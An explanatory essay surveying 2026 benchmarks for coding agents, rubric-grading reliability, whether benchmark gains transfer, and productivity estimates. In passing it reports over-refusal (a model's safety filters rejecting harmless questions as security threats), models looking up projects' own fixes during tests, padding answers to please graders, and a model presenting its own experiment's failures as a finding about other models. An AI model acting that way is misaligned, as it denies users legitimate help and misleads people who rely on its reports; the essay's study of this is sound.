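Mergeability is a stricter standard than passing the tests, but it is incomplete because maintainers also miss problems. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones from the same popular projects. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans. The same agent wrote the fix in about 70% of cases, so some of the difference may come from projects that use agents heavily and can keep making corrections with little effort.

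*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to speed up slow code. Nine either didn't significantly speed up the main workload or slowed it down, and nearly half changed the program's behavior on inputs that their tests didn't cover. The maintainers would have learned more about these fixes from a simple measurement than they did from reading the code.

The standard for merging is also moving, as METR had warned it might. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, compared 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in projects without agents, so the agents may not be the cause. If reviewers have become more lenient, newer models could win more approvals without writing better code. Anyone repeating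 METR's study would also need to have the human patches reviewed again, because the 68% baseline might no longer hold.

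## SWE Atlas and other benchmarks for work that unit tests miss

Several benchmarks from 2026 try to score the kinds of quality that METR's maintainers found lacking. Most use rubric grading, in which people or a language model mark the work against a written list of criteria.

SWE Atlas, from Scale AI, has 124 questions about existing code, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 refactoring tasks, drawn from 18 open-source repositories. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) argue that focusing too much on fixing issues could produce agents that are excellent "patchers" but poor "engineers". Experienced software engineers wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and deliberately left many of the requests vague. Claude Opus 4.5 then marks each criterion yes or no.

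### What the agent hands in

| | Questions | Test writing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work handed in | A written answer | New tests and a list of them | A patch |
| Check by program | The agent left the code unchanged | The tests pass on working code and fail on broken code | Existing and hidden tests pass |
| Average number of criteria | 10.5 | 17.1 | 17.4 |
| Mandatory criteria | All | Which cases the tests cover | Structure, cleanup, no harmful side effects |
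| Criteria that don't affect the score | None | Where the tests go, project conventions | Documentation |

An agent must pass the program's check and every mandatory criterion to get credit for a task.

The questions usually require running the software as well as reading its code. One is about why SimpleLogin, a service that hides people's email addresses, sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 started a database, added two contacts with the same reply address, and showed replies going to the wrong person. But it got no credit because it never tried a reply that matched no contact, which was a mandatory criterion. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which only read the code and met a third of the criteria, also got no credit.

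In test-writing tasks, the agent receives a project that lacks tests for some important behavior. The grading program runs the agent's tests on the working code, replaces the function under test with a nonfunctional stub, and runs the tests again. This is a simple form of mutation testing, which checks whether tests fail when the code is deliberately broken. In paperless-ngx, a document archive, the stub for processing mail always returned zero. GPT-5.4 had tested a case in which all the messages had already been read. Zero was the correct result in that case, so the test still passed with the stub in place.

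The rule can also penalize a sensible test. On the test-writing page of *SWE Atlas*, the leaderboards where Scale AI publishes the scores, Scale Labs states that every listed test must fail once the code is broken. The library engineer's second test renews a loan and checks that the job queues no message. If a stub returned without queuing anything, this test would still pass, and the agent would fail the task. Some stubs raise an error instead, which would avoid the problem. Yet Raghavendra and colleagues criticize agents for rarely testing what a function should *not* do. To satisfy both demands, an agent would have to check a renewed loan and an ordinary one in the same test.

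Refactoring tasks are about twice as large as those in SWE-Bench Pro, measured by lines changed. In one, the agent must move SimpleLogin's code for deleting a customer's domain out of a controller, which handles web requests, and into a separate function. Existing tests can check that domains still get deleted. The rubric also requires that the controller calls the new function and that four imports it no longer needs are removed.

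### Scores and common failures

According to *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026), the best systems scored in the 40s, in percent, in May 2026. Newer models have passed 50% on questions and test writing. The refactoring scores below predate the first four models in the table.

| Model | Questions | Test writing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.2% | 62.2% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.0% | 67.0% | – |
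| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 50.7% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.0% | 53.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3% | 49.6% | 46.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.0% | 55.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.8% | 44.4% | 44.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |

Each score has a margin of error of five to seven points. Fable 5's low score on questions is partly due to its safety filters, which flagged some harmless questions as security threats. Scale Labs counts these refusals as failures because a user would get no answer.

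Models fail the three kinds of task in different ways. In a breakdown of failed criteria on the questions, GPT models mostly ran experiments but left parts of the question unanswered. Claude models' most common fault (46%) was explaining the code without the runtime evidence the question called for. In test writing, agents tend to cover the cases where everything goes right and to check results too loosely. The models that write the most tests also fail the mutation check more often.

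Refactoring provides the best evidence for using a rubric. Scale Labs reports that 65% to 75% of each model's refactorings pass the tests, so tests alone would barely distinguish the models. The share that meets all mandatory criteria ranges from under 35% for weaker models to 55% for stronger ones. The usual faults are leaving the old code in place after copying it elsewhere, and updating only some of the places that use a function. In k6, a tool for testing websites under heavy load, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to replace two methods with one, but it added the new method and kept both old ones. A hidden test also caught a second mistake. Most models also leave outdated comments and documentation behind, but those criteria don't count towards the score.

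The refactoring solutions come from merged pull requests, so contamination is possible here too. Raghavendra and colleagues compared passing patches with the originals. Of all the lines added by either the model or the original developer, an average of 35% appeared in both patches for GPT-5.4 and 51% for Opus 4.6. They consider this overlap too low for the patches to have been memorized, although a few could still be copies. Models looking up solutions during the test became a larger problem. In July 2026, Scale Labs changed the test-writing data because Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started to retrieve the projects' own fixes.

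### Do models rank as they do on issue fixing?

Scale Labs points out that models with more than 80% on SWE-bench Verified scored below 45% on test writing when the test-writing leaderboard opened. This doesn't mean they are half as good at writing tests as at fixing issues, because Scale AI had its experts make sure the test-writing tasks were hard enough, and a single missed criterion can fail a task.

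Comparing rankings avoids this problem, because the difficulty of each benchmark doesn't matter. OpenAI's September table gives DeepSWE scores for six models that also have SWE Atlas scores. DeepSWE covers features as well as fixes, but tests of behavior decide the result, as they do in issue-fixing benchmarks.

| Model | Rank on DeepSWE | Rank on questions | Rank on test writing |
|---|---|---|---|
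| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The model that ranks last on DeepSWE is the best of the six at writing tests, and the DeepSWE leader is fifth. But less than seven points separate the models on DeepSWE, so their order there could easily change on a rerun. The models also ran with different agent software. The table shows only that DeepSWE can't be used to pick the best test writer among leading models.

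Rankings also change between task types within SWE Atlas. In the same simple scaffold, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored about 30% on test writing, but they scored 10% and 34%, respectively, on refactoring.

### Documentation, and when to leave it alone

*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can maintain a product's user documentation. Each of the 292 items gives the agent a repository and either a code change or a report that something is missing from the documentation. The documentation needs an update in 205 items and should be left unchanged in the other 87, for instance because the code change only made an internal step faster.

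A language model grades each patch against criteria written for that item. The patch score is the percentage of criteria met, with deductions for faults such as invented commands. A critical fault caps the score at 60. If an agent documented the library's reminders and met nine of ten criteria, but did not mention that members must opt in, it would score 60 instead of 90.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the average patch quality on items that need an update and the percentage of the other items that the agent left alone.

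overall score = (2 × quality × percentage left alone) ÷ (quality + percentage left alone)

An agent that always edits scores zero, as does one that never edits. These are four of the seven agents, on the 117 items that the researchers keep private:

| Model | Patch quality | Correctly left alone | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 34.1 | 77.1% | 47.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.1 | 48.6% | 46.2 |
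| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1 | 85.7% | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.0 | 28.6% | 34.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best documentation but also edited 18 of the 35 manuals that needed no change. Unnecessary edits would be a bigger nuisance in practice than in the benchmark. Liu and colleagues estimate that for every routine pull request that needs new documentation, six do not, so at the same error rate a maintainer would get about three unnecessary patches for each useful one.

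In a separate audit, only 6% of the patches contained invented material. The most common fault, found in 45.5%, was omitting something readers need to finish their task. For example, one patch for Strawberry, a Python library, correctly explained how to select an older version of a related standard but not why a user would want to.

The labels for the items that need no change are less reliable than the others. Some rest only on the fact that nobody updated the documentation within 90 days, and people do forget. GPT-5.6 Sol also did the research behind the criteria, which may have helped it as a contestant, since a model could be more likely to write what it considers important. A second model from another company audited the criteria to reduce this risk. (Two of the researchers work for Promptless, a company that sells documentation agents, but its product is not among the seven tested.)

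### Repository governance

*SWE-Prometheus* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent only a repository and a general instruction to make it easier to maintain, with no issue to resolve. The benchmark covers 60 repositories and six areas: tests and automatic checks, code quality rules, documentation, structure, reproducible setup, and the security of dependencies. A program runs the same commands before and after the agent's work, and two language models then use the results to score each area from 1 to 5.

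The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, averaged over the areas:

improvement in one area = (score after − score before) ÷ (5 − score before)

Raising an area from 2 to 4 gives 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. On the 22 public repositories, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash tied for the highest average, 0.576, and MiniMax-M3 had the lowest, 0.057. These averages leave out repositories where the agent broke existing behavior. GLM-5.3-Flash did this in five repositories and Kimi-K3 in one. Counting those repositories as zero improvement lowers Kimi-K3's average to 0.550 and GLM-5.3-Flash's to 0.445.

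Wu and colleagues also added a fixed template of standard files to ten of the repositories without looking at the repositories first. It scored 0.272, higher than the scores of two of the ten models. In one repository, the template's only test asserted that true is true. The test passed and the judges gave credit for it, though a separate style check found 117 errors. Only two models beat the better of two such templates on most of the ten repositories. The template achieved nothing on reproducible setup or dependencies, which suggests that scores in those areas are harder to get without real work.

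The benchmark also has trouble detecting damage to existing behavior. When Wu and colleagues planted faults in the 60 repositories, the tests of existing behavior detected them in only 24. Agents appeared to break behavior in 13% of runs where the tests could detect planted faults, and in none where the tests checked nothing meaningful. A model's record of breaking nothing is therefore little evidence that it did no damage, unless the tests could have detected it.

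### Requirements that change

FeatureLoop keeps executable tests but adds requirements in stages. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 61 tasks from 34 repositories, and each task has two to eight stages. For the library, the first stage might be to send reminders, the second to cancel them after a renewal and the third to text only members who have agreed. At every stage, the code must still meet all the earlier requirements. An automated user supplies the next requirement. In one version of the test, it also reports failures and allows up to two corrections per stage.

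| What the user provides | Tasks completed, average of 12 models |
|---|---|
| All requirements at the start | 40.3% |
| One requirement at a time | 51.6% |
| One at a time, with reports of failures | 64.1% |

GPT-6 Astra did best in the last version, with 72.1%. But agents fully corrected only 15.4% of the stages that failed after their first response, using the corrections they were permitted. Sometimes they fixed the reported fault but left another requirement broken. Of the requirements that had worked at one stage and were tested again later, 11.4% failed a retest.

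Feng and colleagues also read the records of failed runs. In 75.3% of them, the agent either hadn't checked what the user would do or had tested a substitute, such as an internal function, while the public version still behaved the old way.

The three versions don't cleanly test whether gradual requirements help, because they also give the agent more turns. The benchmark also covers only part of requirements work. Its users add requirements but never withdraw or contradict them, and each task has one fixed path. The agent doesn't have to ask questions to discover the need for consent, because the user eventually mentions it.

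### Build, configuration and monitoring

"DevOps" is the practice of combining development with running the software. *DevOps-Gym* (2026) has tasks from more than 30 repositories:

| Kind of task | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving issues | 310 | 43% |
| Writing tests that reproduce a bug | 310 | 43% |
| Building and configuring a project | 54 | 7% |
| Monitoring a running program | 34 | 5% |
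| All four in sequence | 18 | 2% |

In the build tasks, an agent might repair a failed build or move a project to a different build system. In the monitoring tasks, it has to detect speed or memory problems while the program runs. The 18 combined tasks are perhaps the most valuable, because the agent has to use what it learned from repairing the build in monitoring, fixing and testing.

But 85% of the benchmark is issue fixing and test generation, collected the same way as in earlier benchmarks, so readers would learn almost nothing about operations from a single average over all the tasks. Of the 34 monitoring tasks, 29 are synthetic and only five come from real projects. None of the four stages covers releasing software to users or rolling back a bad release, so the library's team couldn't use the benchmark to predict how an agent would handle a night when every member got two messages.

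### Why these areas stayed empty

One reason is that there is no single right answer. Two good manuals can share hardly a sentence, so comparing an agent's version with the original would reject good work. Liu and colleagues first tried two other ways to avoid rubrics. They had a model answer questions using the new documentation, but the questions were often too broad or about technical details that readers don't care about. They also turned the instructions into programs and ran them, but when a run failed, they often couldn't tell whether the problem was in the agent's text, an older page, the environment or the program itself.

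The original human work can't always serve as the standard either. A maintainer of OpenCost, a tool for tracking cloud costs, merged documentation that told readers to store a credential in one part of the system and use it from another, which can't work.

For many decisions, a project's history lacks the records that a benchmark would need. When a maintainer chooses among 30 waiting pull requests, the history shows what got merged, but not what would have happened with another choice. Xiong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *BulkPR-Bench*, therefore had to write 581 new pull requests for 18 real repositories and run combinations of them to find out which were safe to merge together. The best of six models scored 66.6% on handling related pull requests, compared with 53.1% for the best simple method of taking them one at a time. Only eight of 324 runs handled a whole queue perfectly. The library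 team's decision to use a nightly job would be even harder to turn into a task, because their note under the diagram may be the only record of the reasoning.

Environments also take so much labor to build that researchers reuse old benchmarks for years, according to *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026). The paper's system uses agents to build the environments from a written description, which takes an average of 36 minutes and costs $0.79 per task. Of the 198 tasks it built, 91% met all the criteria in a later check. A general-purpose coding agent given the same descriptions produced only 10 valid tasks out of 200.

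This makes new benchmarks much cheaper to build, but Bouzenia and Pradel tried it on program repair, reproducing bugs, tuning compilers and fixing warnings, where running a program can show whether the answer is right. It could therefore produce more benchmarks in areas that already have many. Benchmarks for monitoring and incident response need a system that runs for a while, with realistic traffic and several connected services, and someone has to know what went wrong in it.

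Finally, some results take months to appear. *SWE-Prometheus* scores a repository immediately after the agent has finished, so it doesn't measure whether the repository's structure will make changes easier a year later. If a benchmark waited a year to measure this, other people would have changed the code by then, and few people would still be using the model.

### How reliable is rubric grading?

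Rubric scores depend on who writes the criteria and who applies them, and people disagree about the criteria. Some of the maintainers Liu and colleagues consulted cared most about style, and others about how pages were organized. One wanted each page to be complete in itself, while another preferred to reveal details gradually. The automatically written rubrics covered 91% of the maintainers' criteria, but 38% of the rubrics' criteria had no match in the maintainers' lists. Many of these were routine checks that reviewers usually leave unsaid.

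Maintainers took 30 minutes to an hour to write each rubric. At that rate, writing rubrics for the 205 items that need an update would take about 100 to 200 hours, not including the time to grade patches.

The measured agreement on applying the criteria is fairly high:

| Benchmark | Comparison | Judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 and people | 200 | kappa 0.88 |
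| SWE Atlas | Three models, in pairs | 1,306 | kappa 0.74 to 0.84 |
| SWE Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5, five repeated runs | 510 | same result every time on 99.2% |
| DoGBench | GPT-5.6 Terra and people | 330 | 93.9% |
| SWE-Prometheus | Two models | 60 | 95% |

Kappa (in full, Cohen's kappa) corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

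Suppose two judges each pass 80% of the criteria. If they decided at random, they would both pass 64% and both fail 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they agree on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or 0.81. The raw percentages for DoGBench and *SWE-Prometheus* include agreement by chance, so readers can't compare them directly with the kappa values. One of the DoGBench researchers also settled disagreements about the human verdicts, so those verdicts are not fully independent.

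Even a small rate of judge error can matter when an answer must meet every criterion to pass. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent. A perfect answer with ten criteria would then pass only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). SWE Atlas uses all-or-nothing grading, so its true scores could be somewhat higher than reported, though wrongly passed criteria would have the opposite effect. Averaging over criteria, as DoGBench mostly does, reduces the effect of each error.

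Agreement between judges also doesn't guarantee a stable score. When Wu and colleagues repeated their whole process on ten unchanged repositories, five of the scores changed. The standard deviation was 0.073, even though the two judges nearly always agreed when they saw the same evidence. Some of the variation may have come from installing and running the software again.

Model judges can also share biases. Claude Opus 4.5 grades all the answers in SWE Atlas, including those from other Claude models, which hold first place in all three categories. Strong favoritism is unlikely, because its grades agree closely with people's and the yes-or-no criteria are narrow. But the 200 judgements covered answers from only two models, so a bias of a few points could have gone unnoticed. Judges may also overlook whole categories of fault unless told what to look for. Liu and colleagues had a model search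 for padded, uninformative writing, and it flagged 3.2% of the patches. When they listed specific signs, such as repeated points and excessive bullet lists, it flagged 7.6%.

Models trained to do well on rubrics may learn to please the grader. On SWE Atlas's codebase questions, longer answers score better, and the top models' answers usually exceed 1,200 words. The reason may only be that thorough investigations take more words to report, but a rubric that penalizes omissions much more than padding encourages models to mention everything.

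Benchmark makers can design against this. DoGBench includes items that need no change, which penalize an agent for writing too much, and the mutation check in SWE Atlas penalizes irrelevant tests. Wu and colleagues' template is an easier precaution. It shows how much credit a rubric gives to work that ignores the project, and other benchmark makers could publish a similar score beside the models' scores.

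## Whether higher scores carry over to other engineering work

Benchmarks for documentation, refactoring and operations are expensive to build and mark. If a model that gets better at fixing issues also gets better at everything else, a cheap test of issue fixing could stand in for them. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of this idea at the programming tools company JetBrains. They took models that other groups had trained to do well on SWE-bench and gave them different tasks, most of them from Django, the project behind almost half of SWE-bench Verified. The training had raised the models' SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 percentage points but lowered most of their scores on the other tasks.

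### Training for SWE-bench

The researchers took a version of Django from April 2022 and made three kinds of task from its methods, which are functions attached to a particular kind of object:

- In generation, the model gets a file with the body of one method removed and a description of what the method should do. It writes the body.
- In completion, it gets the file up to the middle of a method and writes the second half.
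- In repair, it gets a file with one damaged method and the error report from Django's tests. It has to find the method and correct it.

Each kind has 359 test items, and an answer is correct if it passes Django's own test suite. The researchers also used 341 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Models had one attempt at each item.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialized set of examples. The seven models in the table below are open models that other groups had fine-tuned on records of agents resolving issues. The figures are changes in percentage points from the model each group started with. (DeepSWE-Preview is a model and is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark.)

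| Fine-tuned model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
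| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Of the 28 results outside SWE-bench, 18 got worse and 10 got better. The largest drops are misleading because they came from SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM, which sometimes failed to follow the instructions, and an answer in the wrong form fails even if the model could have solved the problem. Among the other five models, 11 results got worse and nine got better. On average, these models lost about one point outside SWE-bench, compared with a gain of about 26 points on it. This looks more like a failure of the gains to transfer than damage to other skills. One point is only three or four test items, and each model ran once, so most of the small changes mean little individually.

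Generation improved in six of the seven models, though never by more than five points. Repair got worse in six of the seven, which is surprising because it is the closest of the four tasks to resolving an issue. A possible reason is that these models had learned to fix bugs as agents, searching files and running code over many turns, while the repair task gave them no tools and one reply. The task could not measure whether a model had become better at finding its way around Django, for example. Shibaev and colleagues left out the tools to isolate the training's effect on the models' coding, but this choice probably hid some of what carried over.

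### Training for one task at a time

In a second experiment, the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves. They trained two Qwen models, a small one and a larger one, on 3,180 examples of a single Django task and then tested them on everything. They kept related classes together when they divided the methods between training and testing, so that a model couldn't pick up an answer from a near-copy in a parent class. These are the changes for the larger model:

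| Trained on | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | +7.0 | −5.6 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
| Completion | +2.0 | +14.5 | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| Repair | +5.0 | −3.4 | +8.9 | −2.6 |

Both models improved on the tasks they were trained on, with the largest gain being 23.1 points for the small model on repair. But 13 of the 18 results on other tasks got worse. After training on completion, the small model dropped 33.2 points on generation because it had overfit to one answer format.

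One kind of training, learning to repair methods, did transfer. It raised the two models' generation scores by 5.0 and 2.8 points, perhaps because a repair also ends with writing a correct method. Spiesberger and colleagues had found a larger effect when training on copies of one set of short Python problems raised a model's score on another set by almost 12 points. The two sets are very similar in form, since in both the model receives a short description and writes a short function. Similar task form may therefore help transfer more than a shared codebase does, though neither study set out to test that.

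### Small models and leading ones

The models in these experiments were small and open, and the best starting model solved only 23% of SWE-bench Verified. Training a model like that on a few thousand examples of one task can easily weaken its other skills. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on a much wider mix of work, so the experiments don't show that a leading model's gains are equally narrow.

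Shibaev and colleagues accept most of this. They write that stronger models tend to beat weaker ones on most tasks and coding ability improves over time. Their doubts are about models with similar scores and models tuned for one benchmark. For example, Qwen3-32B beats Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench Verified by 23.0% to 7.0%, but loses to it on completion by 43.5% to 60.2%. They call this single reversal suggestive but not definitive.

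People who read a leaderboard usually can't tell which kind of training produced a gain. JetBrains' *The Benchmark Meaning Gap*, a plainer account of the study, uses its title phrase for the difference between what a benchmark measures and what people take the score to mean. The paper shows how this gap grows, using the example of Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese open model. Its developers reported results on eight benchmarks, five of them similar to SWE-bench, and described the results as exceptional performance in coding and agentic tasks. A blogger unconnected to them then compared the model's 67% on SWE-bench with 54.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and wrote that Chinese models were winning. Each step is small, but the blogger's claim about national standing was based on bug fixes in 12 Python projects.

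### Scores that rise together

There is a good argument that higher scores do carry over to other engineering work. Newer models do better than older ones on nearly every benchmark, including many that nobody trained them for. This suggests a shared ability that even a narrow test could measure.

Some of the evidence comes from well outside coding. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech collected more than 17,000 evaluations of AI work on over 3,000 text-based tasks, made by people who do the jobs concerned. They found performance rising quickly across a wide range of work, with little sign of sudden surges in ability on small groups of tasks.

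The Remote Labor Index is a harder test. It consists of 240 freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and web applications, which took people an average of 29 hours each (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. Part of the rise comes from better scaffolds, and most of the projects are not software. Still, a sceptic about coding benchmarks might not have expected this improvement, because no model could achieve it by memorizing patches from Django.

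These results make it hard to believe that progress on coding benchmarks is all specialization. They don't show that a narrow score is enough to choose a model, though. Suppose a model from 2024 scores 20% on issue fixing and 10% on documentation, and one from 2025 scores 50% and 30%. Three models come out in 2026:

| Model | Issue fixing | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 55% |
| B | 82% | 50% |
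| C | 84% | 45% |

Over the three years together, issue-fixing scores predict documentation scores very well. In 2026 alone the ranking is reversed, so a team that picked the best bug fixer would get the worst documentation.

The scores may have risen together without any one skill improving another. A company that releases a new model has usually changed many things at once, such as computing power, training data and tools, and these changes can lift every score. The JetBrains experiment changed only the training for one kind of task, and the other scores mostly stayed the same or fell. Both findings can be right, because general improvements raise every score while practice on issue fixing mainly raises scores on issue fixing. A company that reports a ten-point gain has probably made general improvements and also trained its model on issue fixing.

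### A test on Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI has compared its Epoch Capabilities Index with the work of its own staff. The index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so it should measure the ability they share much better than any single coding benchmark does.

In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks drawn from Epoch's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standard it expects of employees. A score is the share of rubric criteria met, and 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

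A score of 65% still means a failed task, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models may also be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier criteria first. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. An engineer would make the same mistake by blaming the texting company for messages that the library's own job had never sent.

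Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement, which is a reason to expect coding scores to overstate ability elsewhere. But Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the average low, so the 65% average understates how much of Epoch's routine work models can do.

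The second round came in November 2026, with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. With about 11 tasks, a 17-point gap equals almost two tasks going from no marks to full marks. A few unlucky attempts could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

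The evidence is mixed on whether an index of software engineering alone would have predicted the gap. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, but calls the model "bad at software engineering", which is consistent with its lower score at Epoch. The previous pair of models fits less well. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164 on the general index, while Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on the software engineering benchmarks. The two models got the same score on Epoch's tasks, so software results would have suggested a gap in October that didn't exist.

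The two pairs of models show that models can tie on a very broad index and still differ in real work by enough that any employer would notice. A tie on one coding benchmark is even weaker evidence that two models are equally good at real work. However, two pairs are too few to establish how well an index predicts real work, and most of Epoch's tasks are research rather than engineering.

### Weighting a score by working time

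Even if a benchmark measures one activity perfectly, its effect on the whole job depends on how much of the job that activity is. A simple way to estimate this is to weight each activity by its share of the working week:

overall score = sum of (share of time × score on that activity)

Suppose issue fixing and similar coding take up 30% of an engineer's time. A new model raises the score on this work from 40% to 90%, while the score on everything else stays at 20%.

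- Before: (0.3 × 40) + (0.7 × 20) = 26%
- After: (0.3 × 90) + (0.7 × 20) = 41%

The headline score has gone up by 50 points and the overall score by 15. The 20% score on the rest of the work doesn't affect the difference, as long as it doesn't change.

A similar calculation works for speed. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, and nothing else changes, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

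Under Amdahl's law, the time spent on other work limits the overall gain from faster coding. Suppose coding takes 30% of a 40-hour week, or 12 hours. If it becomes ten times as fast, it takes 1.2 hours, but the other 28 hours stay the same. The engineer finishes in 29.2 hours, a speed-up of about 1.37. If coding took no time at all, the engineer would still need 28 hours, and the speed-up would be only 1.43.

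The answer depends heavily on how much of developers' work is coding, and surveys of developers at Microsoft and elsewhere disagree about that share. The shares below count coding and debugging together, and the last also includes refactoring.

| Share of time | Where the share comes from | Points added by a rise from 40% to 90% | Speed-up if this work is ten times as fast | Speed-up if it takes no time |
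|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Microsoft survey | 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 30% | Assumed in the examples | 15 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 43% | 2026 survey | 21.5 | 1.63 | 1.75 |
| 60% | Broad definition | 30 | 2.17 | 2.50 |

All the shares probably overstate how much engineering work an issue-fixing benchmark covers, because the coding and debugging that people report in surveys includes exploratory work, large new features and problems nobody has written up as an issue.

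### When the arithmetic fails

The two formulas are useful for checking a claim quickly, but each rests on assumptions that often don't hold.

A pass rate doesn't measure how much time a model saves. If a model gets nine patches in ten right, an engineer still has to find the tenth, which usually means checking all of them. Rerunning the tests isn't enough, since METR's maintainers refused almost half of the patches that had passed them. If checking takes five hours a week, the engineer in the example needs 34.2 hours, and the speed-up falls from 1.37 to 1.17. With 10.8 hours of checking, the speed-up disappears. Brand and Burnham expect something like this in other professions, with tasks getting done faster while people spend a growing share of their time planning, delegating and checking.

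The assumption most likely to make the 1.37 too low is that AI doesn't speed up the other 70% of the work. An agent can also draft the library's documentation, summarize its error logs and answer a new engineer's questions. If the remaining work went just 1.25 times as fast, the week would shrink to 23.6 hours and the speed-up would be 1.69, which is more than any further gain in coding alone could achieve.

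A time-weighted average also lets good code make up for a misunderstood requirement, but a library can't use a well-written program that texts people who never agreed to it. It may be more realistic to treat the steps as a chain in which each has to succeed. If the team gets the requirements right 60% of the time, and the code is right 40% of the time, a feature succeeds in 24% of cases (0.6 × 0.4). Raising the code's rate to 90% brings this to 54%. The gain is 30 points, twice as large as in the weighted average, but even perfect code can't take the total above 60%. (This assumes that mistakes in the two steps are unrelated.)

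Faster coding also does little to shorten a project that is mostly waiting. Suppose the text reminders take 20 working days from request to release, with two days of coding and the rest spent waiting for legal advice about consent, for a reviewer and for the monthly release. Making coding ten times as fast would change the engineer's week a great deal, but members would get the reminders after 18.2 days instead of 20.

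Finally, the share of time engineers spend on each kind of work changes when writing code gets faster. A team may write more code, take on jobs that weren't worth doing before, or find that review has become the bottleneck. A 2024 survey describes how people divided their time when writing code was slow, so its figures may no longer apply.

### Productivity trials

Experiments on working developers avoid some of these assumptions by measuring how long whole tasks take. The best-known one, now mainly of historical interest, ran between February and June 2025. METR had experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 2% to 39%.

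METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives these results for more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

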